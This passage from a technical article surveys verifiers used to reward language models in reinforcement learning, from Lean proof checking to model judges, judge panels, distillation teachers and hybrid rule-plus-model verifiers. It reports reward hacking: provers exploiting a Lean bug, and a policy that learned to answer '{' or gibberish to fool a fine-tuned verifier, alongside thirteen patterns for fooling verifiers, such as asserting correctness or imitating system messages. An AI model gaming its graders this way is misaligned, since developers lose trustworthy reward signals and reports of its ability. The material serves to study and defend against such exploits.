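That surrounding code has to block several ways of getting a proof accepted without proving the theorem. A policy could alter the theorem, leave a gap in the proof with Lean's placeholder `sorry`, or add an axiom that assumes the result. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), which describes a 560-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Meituan, parses the original statement and the submitted proof and compares their structure. *AIProver* (2026) reports that the reward for Mistral's Leanstral 1.5 model excludes proofs that use `sorry` or non-standard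 axioms.

Lean has had bugs. Before version 4.20.0, the `apply?` tactic could report success without producing a theorem that had passed the usual kernel check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depended on this bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that such provers "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". Three proofs are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they are a good reason to use the strictest checks during training as well as in the final evaluation. Rajan found another bypass in a Terminal-Bench task, where a custom tactic switched off the kernel's check and the grader accepted the proof.

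### When the formal statement is wrong

Even when the proof checker works correctly, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If someone translates a problem about integers but uses natural numbers by mistake, the false claim that a − b ≥ 0 for all a and b becomes true and easy to prove. The mistake can also make a true claim false: n − 1 < n no longer holds for all n, because at n = 0 both sides are 0.

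Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five widely used benchmarks and found several other kinds of fault, which affect the reward in different ways:

| Fault | Example | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | The problem asks for an inequality and the cases of equality, but the statement contains only the inequality | Pays for half the task |
| Contradictory assumptions | The statement assumes that a sequence has no period shorter than N, which Lean's definition makes impossible | Pays for a trivial proof, since anything follows from a contradiction |
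| Error in the source problem | Two variables are swapped in the general solution of an equation | Never pays, because no proof exists |
| Axiom in the problem file | The file already assumes the result | Can pay for citing the axiom |

Their automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings in 13 versions of these benchmarks, which contain 10,318 problems in all. Most of the findings are warnings, such as 1,518 possible divisions by zero (which Lean evaluates as 0) and 796 subtractions that may be cut off at 0. The checkers proved the fault mechanically in 398 cases. Of these, 208 were in ProverBench, where 199 findings concerned axioms. The versions overlap and many of the warnings may be harmless, so neither total is an error rate.

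Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. During training, an unprovable statement mostly wastes computing power, since every response scores 0. A contradictory statement is worse, because it rewards the policy for finding the contradiction. A statement that differs from the intended one may do little harm if the aim is to practise writing Lean proofs, because the proof is still valid.

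These faults are hard to find and remove by hand at the scale of training. AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system introduced in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, learned from problems that a model had translated into Lean. There were 80 million of them, according to Nature Asia. LongCat-Flash-Prover's developers use another model to discard translations that don't match the original problem. The prover's reward therefore depends partly on a model's judgement, even though Lean checks the proofs.

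Models are only moderately good at this kind of screening. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults that Ammanamanchi and colleagues had identified, but only 24% of its flags were correct. That error rate may be acceptable when translations are plentiful and losing a good one matters little. The screening is much less useful for repairing a small benchmark, where a person has to check every flag.

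A strong prover can also expose faulty statements. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose models a simple interface to Lean and let them work until a validator accepted a proof or the budget ran out. On Formal Conjectures, a collection of research problems written in Lean, the system settled eight problems marked as open. It also found short disproofs of the Lean versions of several famous conjectures. One was the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians have already proved. Its Lean version could be disproved because it left out a hypothesis.

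### Provers trained on Lean's verdicts

Despite these faults, proof-checker rewards have worked well. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition. Seed-Prover 1.5's reward approached 90% during training. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that the resulting model solved 359 of 660 older Putnam problems, while its predecessor solved 331 using more computing power per problem.

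LongCat-Flash-Prover proved 97.1% of the problems in MiniF2F, an older benchmark, and 41.5% of those in PutnamBench. Its developers had replaced the benchmark statements they judged unfaithful with their own model's translations, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with other systems'.

Checking proofs on this scale takes dedicated software. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes one such tool, Kimina Lean Server, which keeps a pool of Lean processes running so that it can check many proofs at once.

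Lean can also locate the step where a proof fails, which makes a more detailed reward possible. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) rewards each tactic as well as the whole proof, using the first error to decide how to score the tactics. More detailed rewards don't always help. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested three additions to a plain success-or-failure reward. One helped slightly, and the other two, which scored how much each tactic automated and how far it advanced the proof, did slightly worse than the plain reward.

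General-purpose models have since caught up with specialised provers. Moalla and colleagues' system, using GPT-5.5, proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, and they consider the other two unsolvable.

Lean can also check proofs that a program meets a written specification. Goedel-Code-Prover, an 8-billion-parameter model, learned to write such proofs through GRPO with rewards from Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that a model that also writes the specification can make it too weak to be meaningful. If the specification of a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it, and Lean will accept the proof.

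## How do models act as verifiers, and how accurate are they?

Models can judge kinds of work that no rule, test suite or proof checker covers. Their accuracy depends heavily on what they have to go on, above all on whether they see a reference answer. The common arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Input | Output | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted general model | Question, reference answer, response | Verdict, with or without written reasoning | Nothing specific to verification |
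| Trained verifier | Question, reference answer, response | Verdict | Responses labelled correct or incorrect against a reference |
| Judge without a reference | Question, response | Verdict, usually after written reasoning | Usually nothing specific to verification |
| Process reward model | Question, solution divided into steps | A score for each step | Steps labelled good or bad |
| Teacher in on-policy distillation | Question, the student's text so far | A probability for each token the student wrote | The teacher's ordinary training |

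### Comparing a response with a reference answer

In the simplest arrangement, the developer just prompts a general-purpose model with the question, the reference answer and the response, and asks whether the response's final answer is equivalent to the reference. The model has to find that answer and compare it with the reference, but it doesn't have to solve the problem.

*xVerify* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a verifier on 6,122 responses to multiple-choice, mathematics, short-answer and classification questions. GPT-4o was right 96.4% of the time. Math-Verify, the rule-based library, was right 65.9% of the time overall and 86.7% on mathematics, the subject it was built for.

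Chen and colleagues wanted similar accuracy from a much smaller model. They collected 191,600 responses from 19 language models on 24 datasets and selected about 37,000 for training. GPT-4o labelled each of these twice, under different prompts, and people checked the harder mathematics problems and the cases where the two labels differed. The researchers then added variants by renumbering multiple-choice options, rewriting mathematical answers in three to five equivalent forms, and rephrasing the sentence that states the final answer using more than 1,000 patterns. They fine-tuned 14 existing models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on the resulting 43,204 examples and named the fine-tuned models xVerify.

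An xVerify model outputs only "correct" or "incorrect". Even the smallest one was right 96.9% of the time on the test set, slightly more often than GPT-4o. Accuracy stopped improving at 7 billion parameters, where it was 97.5%.

On datasets not used in training, the smallest model's accuracy was still 95.5% overall and 91.9% on mathematics. But its F1 score on mathematics, which combines precision and recall, was only 80.0%. These two mathematics figures imply that fewer than a quarter of the responses were correct, so a verifier that rejected every response would have been more than 75% accurate. On such a dataset, a verifier can have high accuracy and still misjudge many of the correct responses.

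Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) focused on harder cases in *CompassVerifier*. They gathered over 1.3 million responses from more than 50 models and had three Qwen2.5 models judge each one. They discarded responses on which all three judges agreed, because these would add little to training. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts. Responses that received consistent verdicts went into the training pool. Human annotators labelled the others, most of which became a test set called VerifierBench.

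The labels include a third option, "invalid", for refusals and for responses that are cut off or endlessly repetitive. Liu and colleagues consider such responses especially prone to reward hacking, and found that general models were bad at recognising them.

CompassVerifier's training data also includes equivalent forms of formulas, checked with algebra software, and examples modelled on known mistakes. To find those mistakes, experts reviewed 5,000 labelled samples and grouped the causes of error. One recurring error was accepting an unsimplified expression when the task was to simplify it, a mistake symbolic algebra checkers also make. Adding both kinds of data raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5%.

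On VerifierBench, the 32-billion-parameter CompassVerifier averaged 90.8%, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1 and 79.0% for one of the larger xVerify models. Mathematics was the hardest subject for all three, at 84.1%, 66.6% and 64.3% respectively. CompassVerifier has an advantage because its training data came from the same pipeline as the test. xVerify scored 97% on its own test set, and the gap between the two results mostly reflects which responses each test includes. VerifierBench leaves out the easy comparisons, and every verifier scores much lower without them.

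### How much does the reference answer help?

Two unrelated benchmarks share the name VerifyBench. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built the earlier one from 1,000 questions in general, logical and mathematical reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect response. At least two people labelled every response. They also built VerifyBench-Hard, which contains 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. Of these responses, 291 are correct.

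| Verifier | Standard set | Standard set, reference removed | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 78.9% | 71.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | not reported | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 74.4% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 75.0% | 54.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 55.4% | 33.9% |
| Math-Verify | 45.9% | not applicable | 32.5% |
| Rejecting every response | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The last row gives the score of a verifier that always answers "incorrect", which follows from the composition of the sets. The hard-set results look poor beside it, since GPT-4o scored less than two points higher. The set is hard partly because of how it was built. It was defined by disagreements among five models, including Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B from the table, and when five models split three to two, at least two of them must be wrong. The hard set therefore shows where model verifiers struggle,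 but it is a poor guide to how often they will be wrong in training.

Most models scored between 5.6 and 19 points lower without the reference answer. Qwen3-32B's score fell by 16.9 points, more than a third of the gap between its original score and chance. Without a reference, the verifier has to work out whether an answer is right instead of checking whether two answers match.

Yan and colleagues found that accuracy varied with the type of answer. On the standard set, GPT-4o correctly judged 96.8% of multiple-choice answers but only 78.1% of equations, while Qwen3-32B correctly judged 99.0% and 87.5%. The models often rejected a list of values because it was in a different order from the reference, or an expression because it was not simplified. Math-Verify scored 83.6% on numbers and 8.6% on text answers, which it isn't designed to parse.

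Trained verifiers do better on the hard set. Liu and colleagues report 89.7% for their largest model. They also found that scores depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B scored 78.5% with their prompt but only about 63% with the one supplied with the benchmark, a larger gap than the one between many of the models. CompassVerifier lost about three points from the same change, and the xVerify models could not follow the unfamiliar prompt at all. A developer who uses an existing trained verifier should keep the prompt it was trained with.

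### Accuracy by subject

The other *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 3,989 questions at university-course or academic-competition level, each with a reference answer and one response from the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The responses average 4,553 tokens and often contain abandoned attempts and revised conclusions, so finding the final answer is part of the difficulty of verifying them. Experts labelled 45% of the responses correct.

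The table gives accuracy when the verifier saw the full response and could write up to about 4,000 tokens of its own.

| Verifier | Mathematics | Chemistry | Biology | Physics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 79.4% | 94.7% | 87.2% | 92.4% | 88.6% |
| xVerify, 9 billion | 82.8% | 96.2% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 90.9% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier, 1.5 billion | 76.2% | 80.7% | 77.9% | 88.8% | 81.9% |
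| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 85.4% | 92.6% | 84.3% | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 74.7% | 83.8% | 83.4% | 95.9% | 84.7% |

Mathematics was again the hardest subject for all the verifiers in the table except Qwen3-14B, which did slightly worse in biology. The trained xVerify models did particularly well in chemistry, where the same answer can be written as a name or a formula, such as "sodium chloride" or NaCl. The biology results deserve less weight because almost all the percentages are multiples of 1/249, which suggests about 250 responses instead of the 1,000 or so in each of the other subjects.

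Li and colleagues conclude that trained verifiers are more accurate and general models more inclusive. The claim about accuracy holds only loosely, since Qwen3-14B had the best overall score in this setting and a 1.5-billion-parameter trained verifier did worse than both Qwen3 models. The difference in inclusiveness matters more for training. On mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter xVerify was 81.6% accurate but recognised only 55.8% of the correct responses, while Qwen3-14B recognised 80.1%. A policy trained with that xVerify model would receive no reward for almost half of its correct mathematics answers.

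### Does written reasoning improve the verdict?

xVerify and CompassVerifier are discriminative verifiers, while the prompted Qwen3 models are generative and reason before the verdict. When Li and colleagues limited output to eight tokens, the Qwen3 models produced no usable verdicts, because they had not finished reasoning. The xVerify models needed only a word and were about as accurate as before.

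Reasoning before giving a verdict seems to help little when the verifier only has to compare an answer with a reference. Chen and colleagues paid $13.09 to have GPT-4o judge their test set directly and $20.15 to have it reason first. Accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.0%, but on the unfamiliar datasets it fell slightly, from 96.2% to 95.9%. Reasoning should matter more when the verifier has to work out the answer itself. It may also make the verifier easier for a policy to exploit, since Gupta and Joshi report that simple patterns fooled generative verifiers far more often than discriminative ones.

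### Judging without a reference

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied generative judges that are given only the question and the response. Each of 15 models, 14 of them open, judged responses from all 15. The 4,444 problems covered mathematics, knowledge and reasoning in natural language, and the researchers scored the judges against the problems' known answers.

The judges became much worse at catching errors as the model that wrote the responses (the generator) became stronger. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong responses from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Recognition of correct responses rose slightly over the same range. Weaker models tend to make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, producing a well-organised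 solution with a wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues checked this explanation with another model, which found fewer surface errors as generators got stronger.

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of correct responses and half of all responses are correct. If it rejects 68% of wrong responses, about 75% of the responses it rewards are correct. If it rejects only 17%, that figure falls to 53%, compared with 50% if it accepted everything. A fixed judge might reject a smaller share of wrong responses as the policy improves during training. However, the experiment compared different finished models, and nobody has yet measured the effect on a single policy as it trains.

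Difficulty mainly affects how often judges reject correct responses. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the response with their own answer, so on hard problems they rejected correct responses because their own answers were wrong. In the hard group, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained such a wrong answer. These rejections are particularly unhelpful in reinforcement learning, where a rare correct response to a hard problem gets the largest advantage if the verifier accepts it.

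A stronger judge helps least on hard problems, where a reference answer would be most useful. On problems of medium difficulty, the judges' accuracy rose almost linearly with their own ability to solve problems. On hard problems, it levelled off at about 65% in mathematics, where chance is 50%, and hardly improved in the other two domains.

Models that verify without a reference can also err towards rejection. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, which rejected 39.2% of correct responses in one test but accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones.

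### Why more judges add little

Having several models vote can compensate for the unreliability of a single judge. This works very well when their errors are independent, because a majority is then unlikely to make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether the errors are independent. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct.

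The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The survey-sampling formula that Xin used for clustered errors in a GRPO group turns this into an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges could not provide more than $1/0.391 \approx 2.6$ effective votes. Five judges already provide 1.96.

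The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

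Choosing judges from different developers did not make their votes independent. The two most correlated judges were Claude and Gemini (0.603), and a panel with one judge per developer had only 1.93 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason before voting increased the correlation, apparently because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes. Excluding one unstable method, more elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting.

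Some of these results may not carry over to checking answers. Whether one sentence implies another is often debatable, and people disagreed about many items, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. But ambiguity cannot fully explain the results, because the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. The comparison with the best judge also slightly favours the single judge, because a developer needs labelled data to know which judge is best. With such data, a developer should probably choose one good judge before paying for nine.

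### Scoring each step

A process reward model can show where a solution went wrong. If a policy tries to solve 3x + 5 = 20 by writing 3x = 15 and then x = 6, the first step should get a high score and the second a low one. The scores can also reveal faulty reasoning behind a right answer.

A process reward model learns from solutions with a label on each step. People labeled the steps in the widely used PRM800K dataset. A cheaper method starts from a given step, samples several ways of finishing the solution, and counts how many reach the right answer. This measures whether the step is promising, not exactly whether it is valid, because a policy can sometimes recover from a mistake. Human labels also contain errors, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of those in PRM800K are wrong.

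Step scores should in theory make training more efficient, but results in practice are mixed. Liu and colleagues note that process verifiers are unstable and expensive, and have not substantially outperformed checking final answers in reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues point to evidence that process verifiers are poor at finding errors in the long responses that reasoning models write. Gupta and Joshi write that a fixed process reward model loses accuracy as the policy changes, and that these models tend to reward the surface form of an argument over its logic.

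### Teachers that grade whole responses

A stronger model can also act as a teacher for a weaker student model. In AI feedback, the teacher grades complete responses or picks the better of two. These judgments can be used directly as rewards or, like human preferences, to train a reward model. A teacher without a reference answer has the weaknesses that Zhou and colleagues measured.

The student can still outperform its teacher at the task, because recognising a good answer is sometimes easier than producing one. For example, multiplying two numbers to check a factorisation is far easier than finding the factors.

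### Teachers that score every token

On-policy distillation uses the teacher differently. The student writes a response, and the teacher reads it and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The teacher never issues a verdict. As *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) sets out, training minimises the KL divergence between the student's next-token probabilities and the teacher's, summed over the positions in the student's own responses. If $p_t$ stands for the student's probabilities at position $t$ and $q_t$ for the teacher's, both given the question and the text so far, the quantity to minimise is

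$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_t \sum_v p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)} \right]$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over responses that the student samples. Computing the inner sum at every position is expensive, so the most common version uses only the token that the student actually wrote, $y_t$. That token gets the reward

$$r_t = \log q_t(y_t) - \log p_t(y_t)$$

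The reward is positive if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does, and negative if lower. Suppose the student is equally likely to continue with "add" or "multiply", and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student's reward for "add" is $\log(0.9/0.5) \approx +0.59$ and for "multiply" $\log(0.1/0.5) \approx -1.61$. The average over the student's choices is −0.51, which is the negative of the KL divergence. It rises to zero only when the two models' probabilities are the same.

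One of several variants, described in *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026), compares the student's 16 most likely tokens, which uses more of the teacher's information with moderate compute. Another, from *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), keeps only the sign of the reward, so "add" would get +1 and "multiply" −1.

The student gets much more feedback from a teacher model than from an answer check. An answer check gives one number for a response of thousands of tokens, and under GRPO it gives no signal when every response in a group fails. The teacher scores each token whether or not any response succeeds, and it needs no reference answer. Because the student generated the text, the feedback also applies to situations the student encounters, including its own mistakes. Older forms of distillation, which train the student on text the teacher generated,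 don't cover those situations well.

This reduces the compute the method needs. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports reproducing a result from Alibaba's Qwen3 project, in which distillation matched reinforcement learning on reasoning benchmarks with a fraction of the compute. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the Qwen team's figure as about a tenth. These comparisons exclude the compute needed to train the teacher. Fu, Huang and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among recent models whose developers report using on-policy distillation or a similar method.

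The student can also learn habits that answer checks don't reward. In an experiment by LMSYS (2026), a student learned its teacher's shorter reasoning style with the task reward set to zero and maintained its performance on the tasks.

This reward gives the student no incentive to surpass the teacher, because the objective is optimized when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, errors included. If the teacher usually makes a certain algebra mistake, the reward pushes the student towards the same mistake. It also pushes the student away from any correct method to which the teacher assigns a low probability.

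The teacher's probabilities may also be a poor guide on text that it would not have written. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) stresses that the teacher scores text written by the student, so a teacher that performs well on its own responses may not give useful scores on the student's. In a toy experiment, *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) found that the reward was unstable when the teacher was uncertain and spread its probability over many tokens.

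Developers can use the LMSYS software to add the teacher's score to an ordinary task reward, so the student gets detailed guidance from the teacher and still receives a reward for a correct answer the teacher would not have given.

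## When is a model verifier worth its cost over a rule?

A model verifier is worth running in training if it recovers enough of the correct responses that the rule rejects to justify the extra time, and if it doesn't accept wrong responses that the policy can learn to produce. The number of correct responses the rule rejects, which limits how many the verifier can recover, varies a lot between datasets.

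### How much do rules miss?

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the fullest comparison in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, testing verifiers on stored responses and then in training. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics training sets and collected two responses to each question. GPT-4o labelled every response by comparing its answer with the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of the labels and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

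The researchers ran three rule-based checkers on the responses of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model. Precision was about 99% or higher on every set. Recall was lowest on Skywork-OR1, the hardest set, where the string-matching checker from the VERL training library accepted 78% of correct responses and Math-Verify accepted 88%. Math-Verify accepted about 95% on the other sets. One correct response that was rejected gave an angle as 45° when the reference answer was π/4.

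The rules had lower recall on responses from stronger models. Huang and colleagues attribute this to questions that only strong models can solve, whose answers tend to take more complicated forms. The rules did much worse outside mathematics, with recall between 35% and 58% on WebInstruct-Verified, a set of general science questions.

### Putting a model behind the rule

The rule was nearly always right when it accepted a response, so the researchers kept its acceptances and sent only the rejected responses to a model, an arrangement called a hybrid verifier. They first used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with no special training as a verifier.

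This model would have been a poor replacement for the rule. On DeepScaleR, one of the four sets, it recognised 77.4% of the correct responses, while Math-Verify recognised 93.5%, apparently because small reasoning models overthink easy comparisons. Combining the two raised recall to 96.8% and lowered precision only from 99.5% to 98.6%. On Skywork-OR1, the combination raised recall less, from 87.7% to 90.3%, and lowered precision more, from 98.8% to 95.4%.

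Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using either Math-Verify alone or a hybrid. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for the first two training sets, and scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for the third. General-verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another team trained to check answers.

| Reward during training | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
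|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The untrained model added 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and made training take 25.7% longer. The gap did not close as training went on, so using the extra time to train for more steps with the rule would probably not have matched that gain. With general-verifier, the gain was about two points on each mathematics set and 3.6 points on the science set, where Math-Verify missed more than half of the correct responses. The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, and a two-point gap between single runs may partly be luck. Still, the larger gain on the science set is what one would expect if the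 benefit comes from correcting false negatives.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

The last row of the table shows the risk of choosing a verifier by its accuracy on stored responses. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B is the same small reasoning model after fine-tuning on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. It was the better choice by recall and precision on the responses that Math-Verify had rejected, where fine-tuning raised its average recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

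After about 450 training iterations on DeepScaleR, the training reward suddenly rose. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o scored responses to 1,000 training questions as a stand-in for the true reward. Those scores soon fell steeply, and benchmark accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to submit a single character such as "{", or a long string of gibberish, as its final answer.

One recorded verdict suggests why this worked. The reference answer was 0.3 and the submitted answer was "{". In its written reasoning, the verifier filled in the missing number from the reference, read the submission as the set {0.3}, and judged the two equivalent. Testing the verifier on the stored responses would rarely reveal this weakness, because those responses were models' attempts to solve the problems.

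The same thing happened on Skywork-OR1 after about 400 steps and on WebInstruct-Verified after about 200. In the science run, the policy ended up slightly worse than the starting model. Training with the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B stayed stable on DeepScaleR, with the training reward close to GPT-4o's scores throughout. (One passage of the paper mistakenly gives this untrained model the name of the fine-tuned one.)

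### Thirteen ways to fool a verifier

Huang and colleagues tested for such weaknesses directly by writing wrong answers in 13 patterns and pairing them with 471 DeepScaleR problems. The policy had already discovered some of these patterns, namely empty symbols and gibberish. Others asserted that the answer was correct, imitated a system message or repeated a word such as "yes". The table shows the percentage of these answers that each verifier accepted.

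| Verifier | Average | Worst pattern | Gaming during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 23.7% | 77.9% | Not tested |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 18.8% | 35.0% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.3% | 25.5% | None seen |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 12.0% | 37.8% | Not tested |
| general-verifier | 7.7% | 28.5% | None seen |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.2% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| xVerify-3B | 0.4% | 1.1% | None seen |
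| xVerify-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.4% | Not tested |

Larger models were usually harder to fool, but specialising in mathematics made models of every size easier to fool. The two xVerify models, which output a verdict without reasoning, resisted almost every misleading answer. Size can't explain this, since the smallest verifier in the table had the lowest acceptance rate. Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer a generative verifier's reasoning, as the "{" example illustrates. They also think that training on a two-way choice teaches a model to ignore irrelevant text. The xVerify models also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving out the reasoning.

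Verifiers with a high acceptance rate on the probe were not always exploited in training. The untrained DeepSeek model accepted 23.6% of the empty symbols and the fine-tuned one 29.5%, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned one. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the untrained verifier's weaknesses. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same starting policy found the "{" exploit when training against the fine-tuned verifier. Chance may have determined which run found it. General-verifier is also generative and fine-tuned, and it accepted 18.1% of the gibberish, but it showed no sign of being exploited on any of the three datasets. The probe is more reliable for showing that a verifier is safe to use than for predicting that a particular run will fail.

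The researchers also trained a policy using the rule followed by xVerify-3B. At every reported checkpoint up to step 550, the training reward was within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the best earlier hybrid, a negligible difference on a 30-question test. The run went 100 steps past the point where the fine-tuned generative verifier had failed. This result supports their advice to prefer discriminative verifiers when the answer only has to match a reference, but it comes from one run with one policy.

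A verifier that resists gaming won't necessarily improve the policy much. Gupta and Joshi cite another experiment in which xVerify was far more accurate than Math-Verify on stored responses but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### A smaller bill for the same idea

*TinyV* (2025) follows the same hybrid design with a model that returns only "True" or "False". The work began with an audit of Big-Math, a large set of mathematics questions, in which language models re-examined responses that a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier had rejected. The models judged 38.5% of these rejected responses correct.

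The developers fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as a verifier on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers that the rule had rejected or might reject. During reinforcement learning, the verifier checks only answers that the rule has rejected, using the question, the reference answer and the extracted answer. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 51.8% over four benchmarks when trained with the rule alone and 54.5% with the rule and verifier together. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average rose from 57.2% to 60.0%. Adding the verifier made each training step about 6% longer.

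Most of that gain comes from one benchmark. The developers built HardVerify-Math from 250 questions that had each produced at least one false negative under Prime Verifier, and the two models gained 10.0 and 6.4 points on it. Their average gains on the other three benchmarks were about 0.2 and 1.6 points. The training questions were also known to cause the rule to make mistakes. Both choices favour the hybrid, and a developer whose data consists of plain numerical answers would probably gain less from it. However, Prime Verifier scored the other three benchmarks, so it may have rejected some correct answers from policies that had learned to use freer formats.

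A version that reasoned before its verdict produced a policy of about the same quality, but training took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. This reasoning probably also explains much of the difference between TinyV's 6% and the 25.7% that Huang and colleagues measured, since both hybrids used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and ran it only after the rule rejected an answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that the TinyV paper does not report how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. Judging by the "{" episode, users would need that figure most.

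### Ranking responses within the rule's verdicts

A hybrid verifier still returns a yes or a no, so a group in which every response fails gives the policy nothing to learn from. HERO, the method that Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose, adds a reward model that gives each response a continuous score. The rule's verdict sets a narrow band, and the reward model decides where in the band a response falls. If $s$ is a response's score, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest scores among responses in its group with the same verdict, the reward is

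$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha \, \dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if the rule rejects} \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta \, \dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if the rule accepts} \end{cases}$$

with a tiny constant in each denominator to avoid division by zero. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, rejected responses get between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. A wrong response that the reward model likes can never overtake one that the rule accepts. A correct response that the rule rejects can't overtake one either, so HERO doesn't fully repair false negatives.

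Under GRPO, the bands limit the reward model's influence only when the rule's verdicts differ within a group. If the rule accepts two responses out of eight, the reward model slightly changes their advantages, from +1.73 each to about +1.84 and +1.61. If the rule rejects all eight and their rewards are evenly spread across the band, dividing by the standard deviation gives the top response about +1.53, however narrow the band is. The reward model alone then determines the update. This gives the policy a signal on questions it can't yet solve, but the rule offers no protection on those questions.

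HERO also multiplies the reward by a weight that is larger for questions where the reward model's scores vary more. Every response to a question shares this weight, so GRPO's usual normalisation would cancel it unless the implementation applies the weight after normalising.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 2,000 problems. They chose the problems by whether the model's own solution passed the rule, so some of the "hard-to-check" ones may just have been hard to solve. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average on four tests that rules can score, and the second is the average on two tests with answers that are hard to check by rule, which GPT-4o scored.

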